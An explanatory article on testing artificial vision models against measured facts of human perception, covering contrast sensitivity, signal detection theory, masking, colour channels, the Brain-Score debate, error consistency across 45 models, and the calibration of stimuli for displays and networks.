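# Testing artificial vision models against measured facts of human perception

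## What is a psychophysical fact, and how can it test a vision model?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes with the physical properties of a stimulus. Its results are numbers and curves that describe, for example, how strong a pattern must be before people notice it, how far two colours must differ before people can tell them apart, or how much a busy background hides a pattern. The field dates from the nineteenth century, when Ernst Heinrich Weber and Gustav Fechner studied the smallest differences that people can perceive. In recent years, researchers have also shown the stimuli from classic experiments to artificial neural networks and compared the networks' responses with those of people.

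### A faint striped patch

Suppose an observer looks at a uniform grey screen. The experimenter adds a patch of soft-edged light and dark stripes, at first too faint to see, and raises their contrast until the observer can just see them. The experimenter then repeats this with stripes of other widths. The observer can see stripes of medium width at a lower contrast than very broad or very fine ones.

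Vision scientists call such a pattern a grating. Reproducing the observation requires physical units for the light, the strength of the stripes and their width.

Light is measured here as luminance, which a light meter can read. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines it in *luminance* (2020) as luminous intensity per unit of projected area in a given direction, in candela per square metre (cd/m²). Brightness is an attribute of perception, which CIE's *brightness* (2020) describes as the amount of light that an area appears to give off. Areas with the same luminance often differ in brightness. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026) shows one series of grey patches, from 0.5 to 120 cd/m², on backgrounds of increasing luminance. A patch of fixed luminance looks darker as its background gets lighter.

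The contrast of a grating is how far its luminance rises above and falls below the mean, as a fraction of the mean. It equals the highest luminance minus the lowest, divided by twice the mean. Stripes that vary between 99 and 101 cd/m² around a mean of 100 have a contrast of 0.01, or 1%.

Width needs more care, because vision depends on the size of the image on the retina, which shrinks with distance. Scientists therefore measure size as visual angle, the angle an object covers at the eye. One centimetre seen from 57 centimetres covers about one degree, roughly the width of a fingernail at arm's length. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree, measured in cycles per degree (cpd), so fine stripes have a high spatial frequency.

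*Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (Campbell and Robson, 1968) measured how much contrast an observer needs to detect a grating. Campbell and Robson displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube with a mean luminance of 500 cd/m² and served as their own subjects. At each spatial frequency, the subject adjusted the contrast until the grating was barely detectable, and five or ten settings gave one detection threshold. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of this threshold, so a threshold of 0.005 means a sensitivity of 200. With a patch two degrees across, sensitivity peaked at 4 cpd and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Sensitivity plotted against spatial frequency is the contrast sensitivity function (CSF). Campbell and Robson credit Schade with first measuring it in people, in 1956.

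Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a billboard to illustrate an everyday effect of the CSF. As the reader walks away, the letters cover a smaller angle, so their strokes move to higher spatial frequencies, and the small print disappears first.

The human CSF varies with viewing conditions and with the observer. When Campbell and Robson enlarged the patch to ten degrees, sensitivity below 3 cpd rose substantially. When they dimmed the screen to 0.05 cd/m², the whole curve shifted to lower sensitivities and frequencies. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) lists further influences, including background colour, the pattern's distance from the point of gaze and the observer's age. Quoted peaks therefore differ. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin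 and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at 2 to 4 cpd, while Landy's *Perception Lecture Notes* puts it at around 4 to 6 cpd. To account for the variation, Ashraf and colleagues pooled 18 studies into one formula, castleCSF, which predicts sensitivity for a stated combination of conditions.

Fourier analysis treats any image, including one of a face or a street, as a sum of gratings. Campbell and Robson asked whether thresholds for smooth gratings predict thresholds for other patterns. A grating with hard edges contains a smooth component of the same stripe width whose contrast is 4/π, or 1.273, times that of the whole pattern. If only this component affects detection near threshold, people should be 1.273 times as sensitive to the hard-edged grating as to the smooth one. At 1 cpd and above, one subject's sensitivity ratio was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. Below about 0.8 cpd the prediction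 failed because the finer components were also visible. Campbell and Robson concluded that the nervous system contains separate mechanisms, later called channels, each sensitive to a limited band of spatial frequencies.

### From answers to thresholds

Near threshold, an observer sees a grating on one trial and misses an identical one on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat each contrast many times and plot the rate of detection against contrast. This curve, the psychometric function, usually has the shape of a stretched S. A common formula for it is the Weibull function,

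P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

where P is the probability of detection at contrast c, α sets the contrast at which the curve rises and β its steepness. The detection threshold is the contrast at which P reaches a fixed value. For a value of one half it is α(ln 2)^(1/β).

The simplest trial shows one image and asks whether it contains a pattern. The trouble with this yes/no design is that the rate of "yes" depends on eyesight and on readiness to say yes. Signal detection theory, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, separates them. On each trial the observer has some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random and is larger on average when a pattern is present. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a personal criterion. A lax criterion yields more hits (yes when the pattern is there) and also more false alarms (yes when it is not). Sensitivity, written d′, is the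 distance between the average evidence with and without the pattern, in units of its standard deviation. An experimenter obtains it by converting both rates into z-scores and subtracting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In Landy's example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.17. An observer who always said yes would be right on every trial with a signal but would show no sensitivity.

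The effect on thresholds can be large. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) plots three psychometric functions for the same underlying sensitivity, with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. By the formula above, the most cautious observer says yes half the time when d′ is 1.96, and the most liberal does so when d′ is only 0.25. A threshold set at 50% "yes" would therefore make the liberal observer look far more sensitive, though the two see equally well.

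Two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC, limits this problem. Each trial contains two images or two intervals, one with the pattern and one without, and the observer must say which one has it. Because "yes" is not an available answer, willingness to say it no longer matters. Some bias can remain, since, as Landy notes, people often favour one of the two intervals. The design also needs more trials for the same precision, which most laboratories accept. A guess is right half the time, so the psychometric function runs only from 50% to 100% correct, and experimenters often set the threshold at 75%. Lesmes and colleagues report that, for the same number of trials, yes/no estimates scatter only 25 to 50% as much as forced-choice ones.

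### Backgrounds and colours

Patterns outside the laboratory rarely appear on a blank background. A background that resembles a pattern makes it harder to see, an effect called masking. Resemblance matters because, according to Landy's lecture notes, one grating masks another only to the extent that the same channel detects both. Masking depends on orientation as well as spatial frequency. The stimuli in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* include horizontal stripes on striped noise, and the stripes are easiest to see when the noise is perpendicular to them and hardest when it is parallel.

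Stronger masks generally make a target harder to detect. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target against a mask of 40% contrast than against one of 15%. But a very faint mask can make a target easier to detect. In *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure*, five observers had to detect an increase in the contrast of a grating. Their thresholds fell when the starting contrast was barely visible and rose when it was higher. The curve of threshold against starting contrast is called a "dipper" because it dips and then climbs.

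Colour adds two more dimensions. Most people have three classes of cone, the light receptors for colour vision, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S). Nerve cells combine the cone signals into channels, as *Plasticity in perception* describes. The luminance channel adds L and M. The two opponent colour channels take differences. One subtracts M from L, or the reverse (roughly red against green), and the other does the same with S and the combined L and M signal (roughly violet against yellow).

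Ewald Hering had inferred opponency long before from the fact that no colour normally looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. Jameson and Hurvich later measured it, in work that *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* summarises. Their observers adjusted the red and green in a yellowish light until it looked neither reddish nor greenish, the point at which the red-green channel's response is zero. In tests of models, Cai and colleagues vary colour along red-green and yellow-violet axes, while *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* uses Jameson and Hurvich's red-green and yellow-blue axes. Each colour channel also has its own CSF, and sensitivity to patterns that vary only in colour does not fall at low spatial frequencies as it does for luminance patterns.

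### The systems under test

An image encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Other software uses the features to classify, search or segment images. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from images without labels. OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match images with captions. Cai and colleagues tested 45 models, including these two and the encoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. None of these encoders outputs a judgement about whether a pattern is visible, so the tester has to derive one from the features.

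Image-quality metrics do output such a judgement. They compare an original image with an altered copy and score how different the two would look to a person. Engineers use these scores to tune displays and compression. Cai and colleagues ran one of these metrics, ColorVideoVDP, alongside the encoders as a reference. It has a model of low-level human vision built in, so close agreement with human thresholds is less surprising than in a network that learned only from photographs.

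Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Most feed the output of an image encoder into a language model. Because they can answer questions, a tester can treat them much like people in a laboratory. For example, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed noise patterns to eight open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. In this yes/no design, a model that tends to answer "yes" can look more sensitive than it is, just as a person can.

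### Four steps of a test

Comparing any vision model with people takes four steps: choosing a measured fact about human perception, generating the stimuli, measuring the model's response, and comparing that response with the human one.

The choice of psychophysical fact determines the rest of the test, because the stimuli must reproduce the conditions under which people were tested. For the striped patch, Cai and colleagues chose the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), with castleCSF as the human reference. The CSF test is one of nine in their set, and others cover luminance, patch size and masking.

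Cai and colleagues generate pairs of images. One is a uniform field, and the other is the same field with a Gabor patch, a grating that fades out towards its edges. Mean luminance is 100 cd/m², and the patches vary in contrast and spatial frequency. The program computes the images in physical units, then converts them to the pixel values that a network expects. A network has no viewing distance, so Cai and colleagues assume 60 pixels per degree, typical of a modern monitor, which makes an image of 224 by 224 pixels 3.7 degrees wide. They call the choice arbitrary, and another value would shift the model's curve along the frequency axis.

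The test needs a read-out, a rule that turns the network's activity or answers into a visibility value. Cai and colleagues take the angle between an encoder's features for the two images, so that a larger angle stands for a more visible pattern. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues count a vision-language model's "yes" answers at each contrast, fit a Weibull function and take the 50% point. The test measures the read-out along with the network, so a good result may come from a clever read-out rather than from the network.

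How a model is compared with people depends on the human data. Where people's thresholds are available for each stimulus, the comparison can be numerical. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use the Pearson correlation to compare the shape of a model's contrast sensitivity function with the human one, and the root mean square error to compare the actual values. A model ten times less sensitive than people at every spatial frequency would have a perfect correlation and a large error.

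For other facts, only the trend is well established. One example is the series of grey patches on lighter and lighter backgrounds. Published brightness measurements are too sparse, or made under conditions too different, to give a human value for every image in the series, but anyone who looks can see that the brightness curve is lower for lighter backgrounds. A tester can check whether the model's curves fall in the same order by using a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences. A model that fails departs from human vision in a basic way, but a model can pass even if its effect is only a hundredth as strong as the human one.

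The same phenomenon can be tested with different comparisons. For masking, *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* gives human reference values only for the curves without a mask and checks the masked curves by rank. Cai and colleagues matched their masking stimuli to published experiments, so they can plot a model's response directly against measured human thresholds.

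## Why is accuracy not enough to show that a model sees like a person?

Most tests of vision models count correct answers. The best known, the annual ImageNet challenge, asked programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. When it ended in 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams scored above 95%, matching or exceeding human accuracy. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites these figures but disputes the conclusion, which many researchers drew from them, that such networks recognise objects much as people do.

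### Shape, texture and stray pixels

A cat in a photograph has a cat's outline and fur, and it often sits on a sofa. A program that relies on any one of these cues will usually be right, so its accuracy does not show which cue it uses. To find out, an experimenter has to separate the cues, as Geirhos and colleagues did in 2019 by covering the shape of one object with the texture of another. People who see the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant call it a cat. In the example that Bowers and colleagues reproduce, a network trained on photographs classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

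In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, to each training photograph in a way that depended on its category. Networks learned to classify the images by these pixels rather than by the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixel. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The networks would score high accuracy on test photographs with the same added pixels, which would hide the problem.

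Accuracy can also hide differences by averaging over them. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) tested object recognition in white noise, where every pixel varies independently, and correlated noise, where neighbouring pixels vary together and form blotches. Compared with people, networks did unusually badly in white noise and were less impaired by correlated noise, so a single average over both could make networks and people look alike. Networks then trained on noisy images resembled people more closely and predicted, image by image, how much noise people could tolerate. At least part of the original difference therefore came from the training images.

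### Brain-Score and its critics

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues launched in 2018, ranks networks by their resemblance to primate vision instead of by accuracy alone. For its brain measures, researchers record how neurons fire in monkeys as the monkeys look at a set of images. The researchers then show the same images to a network and fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's firing from the activity of the network's units. The better the prediction, the higher the score. Other measures compare the network's classification errors with those of people and monkeys. Researchers had submitted more than 200 models by the time Bowers and colleagues wrote.

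DiCarlo and colleagues defend this approach in a reply to Bowers and colleagues. They argue that because vision works on images, a theory of vision must eventually predict the response to any image. A public platform lets anyone submit a model or add a test. Some networks predict neural responses moderately well at several stages of the visual system and also predict part of the pattern of human errors. DiCarlo and colleagues know of no other kind of model that does as much.

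Bowers and colleagues object that a model can make good predictions without working like the system it predicts. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock though the two have nothing in common inside. Dujmović and colleagues showed that the same can happen with networks and brains. They trained a network on photographs with added patches of pixels that gave away what the object was, then compared it with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently each system responds to every pair of images and then correlates the two sets of differences. By choosing where to put the patches, they could raise the network's similarity score to the level of networks trained on ordinary photographs, even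 though the network classified objects by their patches, which monkeys do not do.

The evidence behind the rankings was also thin when Bowers and colleagues examined it. The scores for inferior temporal cortex rested on five studies, which together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Models' scores on two tests of the same early visual area, V1, correlated at only 0.42. One small network ranked in the top ten on the first test, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the second, with 0.245. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain responses fairly well.

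Most of the published replies accept that the networks of the time failed to reproduce many findings from psychology. They disagree about what follows.

DiCarlo and colleagues doubt that hand-made stimuli can lead to a general theory, because such stimuli cover "a near-zero fraction of image space". They propose to turn the experiments that Bowers and colleagues cite into Brain-Score tests. They report that on the first of these, a test of sensitivity to the overall arrangement of a shape, some networks already fall within the range of human variation. The original experiment had shown large differences between people and the four networks tested. Bowers and colleagues welcome the new test but say it should score how a model responds to the change the experimenter made, because an average over all images would hide that response again.

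Golan and colleagues argue that researchers don't have to choose between natural images and controlled experiments. Experiments test specific questions but may miss what vision has to do in ordinary conditions, while large sets of natural images cover those conditions but may not distinguish between rival explanations. A good model should account for both. They add that the discovery of the texture bias led researchers to training methods that make networks rely more on larger structures, which they see as how a field should progress. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), also see no evidence that future networks will be unable to overcome at least some of the listed failures.

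One of the main disputes is how far training can close the gap. Hermann and colleagues expect networks to become more human-like if they learn to move around and handle objects, because shape matters more than texture for those tasks. Bowers and colleagues point to an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which people and networks sorted invented objects into categories. Each category had a typical shape and a second clue, such as a coloured segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other clues at all. The networks relied on the other clues, even after earlier training had taught them to favour shape, and even when the experimenters then froze 49 of the network's 50 layers. This is evidence that training history does not fully explain the gap, though it does not rule out that much richer training would close it.

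The models at the top of Brain-Score may still see like people, but the score alone cannot show that they do. The reply from DiCarlo and colleagues does not address the problem of giveaway cues, and we cannot expect greater accuracy to solve it. Linsley and Serre observe in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) that the mismatch with human vision has been growing as networks become more accurate.

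### Do the same images cause errors?

If two observers work in the same way, they should find the same images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used this idea in 2020 to compare networks with people. Their measure, error consistency, is the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters.

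Suppose a person and a model each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They will therefore agree, in the sense of being both right or both wrong, on 68% of the pictures by chance. Error consistency rescales the observed agreement so that chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

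κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Now suppose 12 of the model's 20 errors are on pictures the person also got wrong. Each then has 8 errors of its own, which leaves 72 pictures that both got right. They agree on 84 pictures, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. With accuracy still at 80%, κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors and −0.25 if they shared none, since they would then agree on only 60 pictures.

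Correcting for chance matters most when observers are accurate. If two observers are each 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance alone, so this level of agreement is not evidence that they see alike.

When Geirhos and colleagues first measured error consistency between people and a range of networks, they found values near chance, including for a network with a very high Brain-Score for behaviour. Networks trained on far more images, such as CLIP with 400 million, later came closer to people. But for images reduced to their edges, Bowers and colleagues report an error consistency of only 0.17 between people and the ten leading models on Brain-Score.

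### Forty-five models on human grouping tasks

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied the measure to more recent systems in a study of grouping. Gestalt psychologists found that people group similar items together and complete partial shapes into whole objects. Athreya and Malladi tested 15 image encoders, 7 vision-language models with public weights and 23 closed commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the human responses came from earlier studies.

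Athreya and Malladi tested models on four tasks. In two, a model had to pick the odd one out of three, either among coloured chart marks (120 sets) or among photographed objects (500 sets). In the third, it had to count the colours in a scatterplot (40 images). In the fourth, it had to name the object in a black silhouette from a list of sixteen, such as "bear" or "bicycle". Ten people had already named the same 80 silhouettes for an earlier study, so on this task Athreya and Malladi could calculate both accuracy and error consistency. They compared the model with the ten people as a group, using the share who were right on each image.

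The ten people were right on 71.9% of trials, and 34 of the 45 models were more accurate. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489, and only four models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Across the 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38, so a model's accuracy rank only roughly predicts its error consistency rank. The table shows some contrasting cases.

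| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0.719 | 0.489 (average pair) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| CLIP (encoder) | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open vision-language model) | 0.700 | 0.452 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |

SigLIP and CLIP both learned to match images with text. SigLIP is clearly more accurate, but CLIP's errors are more like people's. Between two successive versions of Claude Opus, accuracy rose slightly, but error consistency with people fell by almost half.

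The other tasks also ranked the models differently, with rank correlations between tasks from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 agreed with people more often than any other encoder on the colours of chart marks, but was average on photographed objects, where CLIP led the encoders. GPT-5.5 did best on the objects, matching people's usual choice in 56% of cases. When people repeat the task, they match that choice in about 86%. The counting task is less informative because there is no record of individual people's answers, so models are scored only on whether they give the number of colours drawn.

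The test used only 80 silhouettes and ten observers, so small differences between models mean little. The count of four depends on the exact cut-off, since four more models score between 0.470 and 0.482. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval includes the human average, so the result shows that it matches people, not that it outperforms them.

The ten people also differ widely. Error consistency between individual pairs ranges from 0.150 to 0.812. The least typical person scores 0.313 against the other nine, and only three of the 34 models that beat human accuracy score lower. Most of these models are therefore less typical than the average person but still within the human range. The finding that accuracy and error consistency diverge is more reliable than any verdict on a single model.

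A model can also match people on silhouettes for more than one reason. Athreya and Malladi chose silhouettes because a black shape without texture should force a model to rely on overall form. But Baker and colleagues, as described by Bowers and colleagues, found that networks can name some silhouettes from small pieces of the outline. Rearranging a silhouette's parts, which destroys the overall form but keeps many local details, harmed the networks less than roughening the contour did, while the opposite was true for people. Error consistency narrows down the possible explanations for a model's answers, and changing the stimulus narrows them further.

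### A model that passed on photographs and failed on stripes

Even a model that uses known mechanisms of human vision can learn the wrong thing from natural images. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2018) shows this with a model that predicts how visible a distortion is to people. The title refers to a 2005 article in which Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended simple laboratory stimuli against the growing preference for natural images.

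The model processes an image in four stages: brightness, contrast, sensitivity to spatial frequency and, last, masking. In the last stage, a bank of filters splits the image into patterns of different spatial frequencies and orientations, roughly as cells in the visual cortex do. Each filter's output is then divided by the activity of its neighbours. Leaving aside its sign, the response x of filter i is

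xᵢ = eᵢ / (bᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eⱼ),

where e is the energy in each filter, H sets how strongly each neighbour j suppresses filter i, and b is a constant that keeps the division in check. Masking comes from the sum in the denominator. When the background contains a pattern that excites suppressive neighbours, the sum grows and the response to the target shrinks.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues had adjusted H and b in this stage so that the model's predictions matched people's ratings as closely as possible, using a public database of photographs with added distortions such as noise and compression damage. The predictions matched the ratings well, and clearly better than those of the Structural Similarity index, a widely used quality measure.

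They then showed the model stripes on striped backgrounds. As in human vision, the model's response grew with contrast and then levelled off, was larger for coarse stripes than for fine ones, and fell when the background was stronger. But fine and coarse backgrounds lowered its response to fine stripes by the same amount, whereas for people a fine background masks fine stripes more than a coarse one does.

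Fitting the model to the database did not ensure that it got masking right. Compression damage in busy parts of a photograph involves masking, but the database has no systematic set of fine and coarse targets on fine and coarse backgrounds. A model can rate thousands of photographs accurately and still be wrong about a combination that they rarely contain. The brightness stage was also wrong when Martinez-Garcia and colleagues fitted it to the same ratings. It came out almost linear, although human brightness perception is strongly nonlinear. They suspect that the photographs covered too narrow a range of luminance to reveal the difference.

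Because each set of stripes mainly excites one group of filters, the error also suggested that the fault was in how the fine-pattern filters were suppressed. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues let filters for different frequencies and orientations suppress one another, gave more weight to suppression by fine patterns and less to suppression by coarse ones, and lowered the constant b. A smaller b makes the response more sensitive to the sum. An increase in the sum from 1 to 3 reduces the response by 15% if b is 10, but by half if b is 1.

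These changes alone would have upset the balance between coarse and fine patterns that the model needed to predict the ratings well. The modified model therefore also has a scaling factor that keeps each group's typical response to natural images unchanged. With it, the model suppressed fine stripes more on fine backgrounds and still predicted the ratings well.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues describe their repair as a demonstration. They tuned the model by hand on the same kind of stripes that had exposed the fault, and judged the result by whether the curves fell in the right order. How well the new model would match measured human thresholds remains an open question. The repair also relied on the model's parameters having known meanings. A large network trained only on data has no such parameters to adjust, so the stripes may reveal a fault without suggesting how to fix it. One option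 then is to alternate training on natural images with training on small sets of artificial ones, as Martinez-Garcia and colleagues propose.

### Earlier test sets

Vision scientists built shared collections of such stimuli before deep networks became common. In 1999 the ModelFest group, an initiative of the Optical Society of America, assembled simple patterns and human contrast thresholds for them, so that researchers could test different models of pattern detection on the same data.

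In 2016, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer introduced PsyPhy, which applied psychophysics to object recognition networks. It altered images step by step, for example by rotating or blurring an object, and plotted a network's accuracy against the strength of the change, producing a curve much like a psychometric function. In 2022, Scheirer's group introduced Psychophysical-Score, which measures how closely a model's curves match those of human volunteers and is presented alongside the model's Brain-Score.

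After the debate over Brain-Score, Bowers and his colleagues built *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments that researchers can run on networks. Each experiment tests one hypothesis about how a network processes images, and most concern objects, shapes and grouping. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* argues that MindSet and Brain-Score both largely leave out facts about contrast, colour and luminance, and it offers a ten-property test to fill that gap.

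### When resemblance does not matter

An engineer may reply that a system that reads X-rays or steers a car only needs to be right, and that it is even better if its reasons are foreign to human vision. A model's score for human likeness can even fall as the model improves. Athreya and Malladi point out that one of their measures, the share of images on which a model gives people's most common answer, drops whenever a model correctly names a silhouette that most people get wrong.

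Human vision is also a questionable standard in places because it has limits and quirks. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue that scientists often do not know which human functions a network should reproduce. They ask, for instance, whether it should reproduce illusions. Without an answer, scientists cannot be sure whether a difference from people is a failure.

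The reply is strong for tasks with a correct answer that the engineer can check under all the conditions of use. It is weaker when the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, as with the giveaway pixels. In that case, a difference from human behaviour can be a sign of future errors, even if nobody wants the system to resemble a person. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* makes the related point that people adapt to changes in light and contrast, and a network that does not may fail on images unlike its training images. This is a reason to test whether a network adapts, but not to require that it adapt exactly as people do.

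When a model stands in for a human viewer, it matters how closely its perception resembles a person's, apart from how accurate it is. Programs already use vision models to screen chart designs for people. According to the studies that Athreya and Malladi cite, people can keep track of about 6 to 12 colours in a chart. A model that easily keeps track of twenty may read charts better than people do, but it will approve charts that people cannot follow.

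## How is a calibrated stimulus made for a digital display and for a network?

A calibrated stimulus is an image whose luminance, colour and size at the eye have known physical values. An ordinary image file stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the light they produce depends on the screen. An experimenter therefore starts with a luminance map, which gives every point of the image a value in cd/m², and then calculates which pixel values would produce that map on a given display.

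### From light to pixel values

The rule that links pixel values to light is the display model. On most screens the light increases much faster than the pixel value. In the middle of the range, doubling the value roughly quadruples the luminance. A common model of a real screen is

L = L_black + (L_peak − L_black) v^γ,

where v is the pixel value as a fraction of its maximum, L_black and L_peak are the luminances at the lowest and highest values, and the exponent γ (gamma) is usually about 2.2.

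Most web images and consumer screens follow a standard called sRGB, which uses a similar curve with a short straight section for very dark values. To encode a luminance, the experimenter divides it by the peak luminance of the display, which gives a fraction f, and then applies

v = 1.055 f^(1/2.4) − 0.055 if f is above 0.0031, and v = 12.92 f if it is not.

Cai and colleagues assume a display with a peak of 400 cd/m². A mean luminance of 100 cd/m² is a quarter of the peak, so f is 0.25 and v is 0.537. Multiplying v by 255 gives 136.96, which rounds to the 8-bit level 137.

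When a person views the image, the screen converts the encoded values back into light, so the intended luminance reaches the eye. A network receives the encoded values directly. Cai and colleagues still encode their stimuli, because nearly all the photographs used to train networks are in sRGB. Their reference metric, ColorVideoVDP, takes luminance as input and needs no encoding.

sRGB encoding changes the pattern that the network receives. A grating that varies between 20 and 180 cd/m² around a mean of 100 has a contrast of 0.8, and its bright and dark bars are equally far from the mean in luminance. In sRGB levels, the mean luminance is at 137, the bright bars are 42 levels above it at 179, and the dark bars are 74 levels below it at 63.

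The same contrast also changes v less in dim patterns. A contrast of 1% changes v by about 0.0025 in each direction at 100 cd/m², but by only 0.0003 at 1 cd/m². Cai and colleagues found that the models they tested lose sensitivity in dim images faster than people do, and they suggest this may be because the models were trained on sRGB images, which hold little information in dark regions.

### What rounding to 8 bits removes

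On the 400 cd/m² display, level 136 produces 98.5 cd/m², level 137 produces 100.1 and level 138 produces 101.7. These levels are about 1.6 cd/m² apart, so every luminance between 99.3 and 100.9 cd/m² is rounded to level 137. A grating with a contrast of 0.5% varies between 99.5 and 100.5 cd/m². After rounding, all its pixels are at level 137 and the image is uniform. A person with a contrast sensitivity of 200 could just detect the same grating on a display with fine enough steps to show it.

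Slightly stronger gratings are reproduced, but with distortion. At a contrast of 0.8%, the dark bars fall to level 136 while the bright bars stay at 137, so half of the pattern is missing. At 1%, both the dark and bright bars appear, but the smooth wave is reduced to three levels with a contrast of 1.6%.

The problem grows as the image gets darker. The table shows the size of one 8-bit step at several luminances on the same display.

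| Luminance (cd/m²) | Nearest sRGB level | One step (cd/m²) | Step as a share of the luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 188 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 137 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 44 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 | 121% |

Cai and colleagues tested contrasts down to 0.1% and background luminances from 0.1 to 200 cd/m². In an 8-bit image, a 0.1% grating at 100 cd/m² would span an eighth of the step between adjacent levels, and a background of 0.1 cd/m² could only be encoded as black or level 1. They therefore modified the models to accept floating-point numbers, which can represent both 0.5371 and 0.5372. This is a small change because networks already calculate in floating point, and the 8-bit limit comes from image files.

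The drawback is that the network receives differences smaller than any 8-bit training photograph could contain. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* points out that 8-bit images with a low dynamic range expose networks to limited variation, so the networks may not develop some of the nonlinear responses that people have. A network's weak response to a 0.1% grating may therefore be partly due to the limits of its training images.

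Many commercial vision-language models don't accept floating-point input, only image files, usually with 8 bits per channel. Assuming a different peak luminance helps little, because one 8-bit step is still 1.2% of the mean when the mean is half the peak. Using 10-bit levels, where the model accepts them, reduces the step at 100 cd/m² to 0.4%. Dithering adds a little random noise before rounding, so that the average over many pixels keeps the weak pattern, but the noise becomes part of the stimulus and may mask the pattern.

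### Pixels per degree and the finest pattern

Spatial frequency requires a further conversion, from pixels to degrees. On a real screen, the number of pixels per degree depends on the pixel spacing and the viewing distance. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) cites a recommendation to watch 4K television from 1.6 to 3.2 times the height of the picture. The screen has about 60 pixels per degree at the nearer distance and about 120 at the farther one, so the spatial frequency of stripes that repeat every 6 pixels rises from 10 to 20 cycles per degree.

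The figure of 60 matches the 20/20 line of an eye chart, where the strokes of the letters are one sixtieth of a degree wide, or one pixel at 60 pixels per degree. When Ashraf and colleagues measured the limit with a high-quality display, the average for black-and-white patterns at the point of gaze was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120. People can therefore see finer patterns than a screen with 60 pixels per degree can show.

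Cai and colleagues use images 3.7 degrees wide, which limits how low the spatial frequency can go. A grating of 0.5 cpd, the lowest frequency in their detection tests, completes fewer than two cycles across the image.

The fine end has a hard limit. A grating needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light bar and one for the dark, so 60 pixels per degree can carry at most 30 cpd. The list of test parameters that Cai and colleagues give runs to 32 cpd. For a pixel at a whole-number position x,

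sin(2π · 32x/60) = −sin(2π · 28x/60),

so a grating computed at 32 cpd has exactly the same pixel values as one at 28 cpd with light and dark exchanged. This effect is called aliasing. At exactly 30 cpd the sine is zero at every whole-number position, and the pattern disappears.

Cai and colleagues warn that their printed figures may show aliasing but say that none was present in the tests. That can be true only for patterns below 30 cpd. The practical effect is probably small, because they score each model at 20 points along the frequency axis. If these are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 32 cpd, the second highest is at 25.7 cpd and only the last is above 30 cpd. That last point should be left out because it compares a model's response to one frequency with human sensitivity to another.

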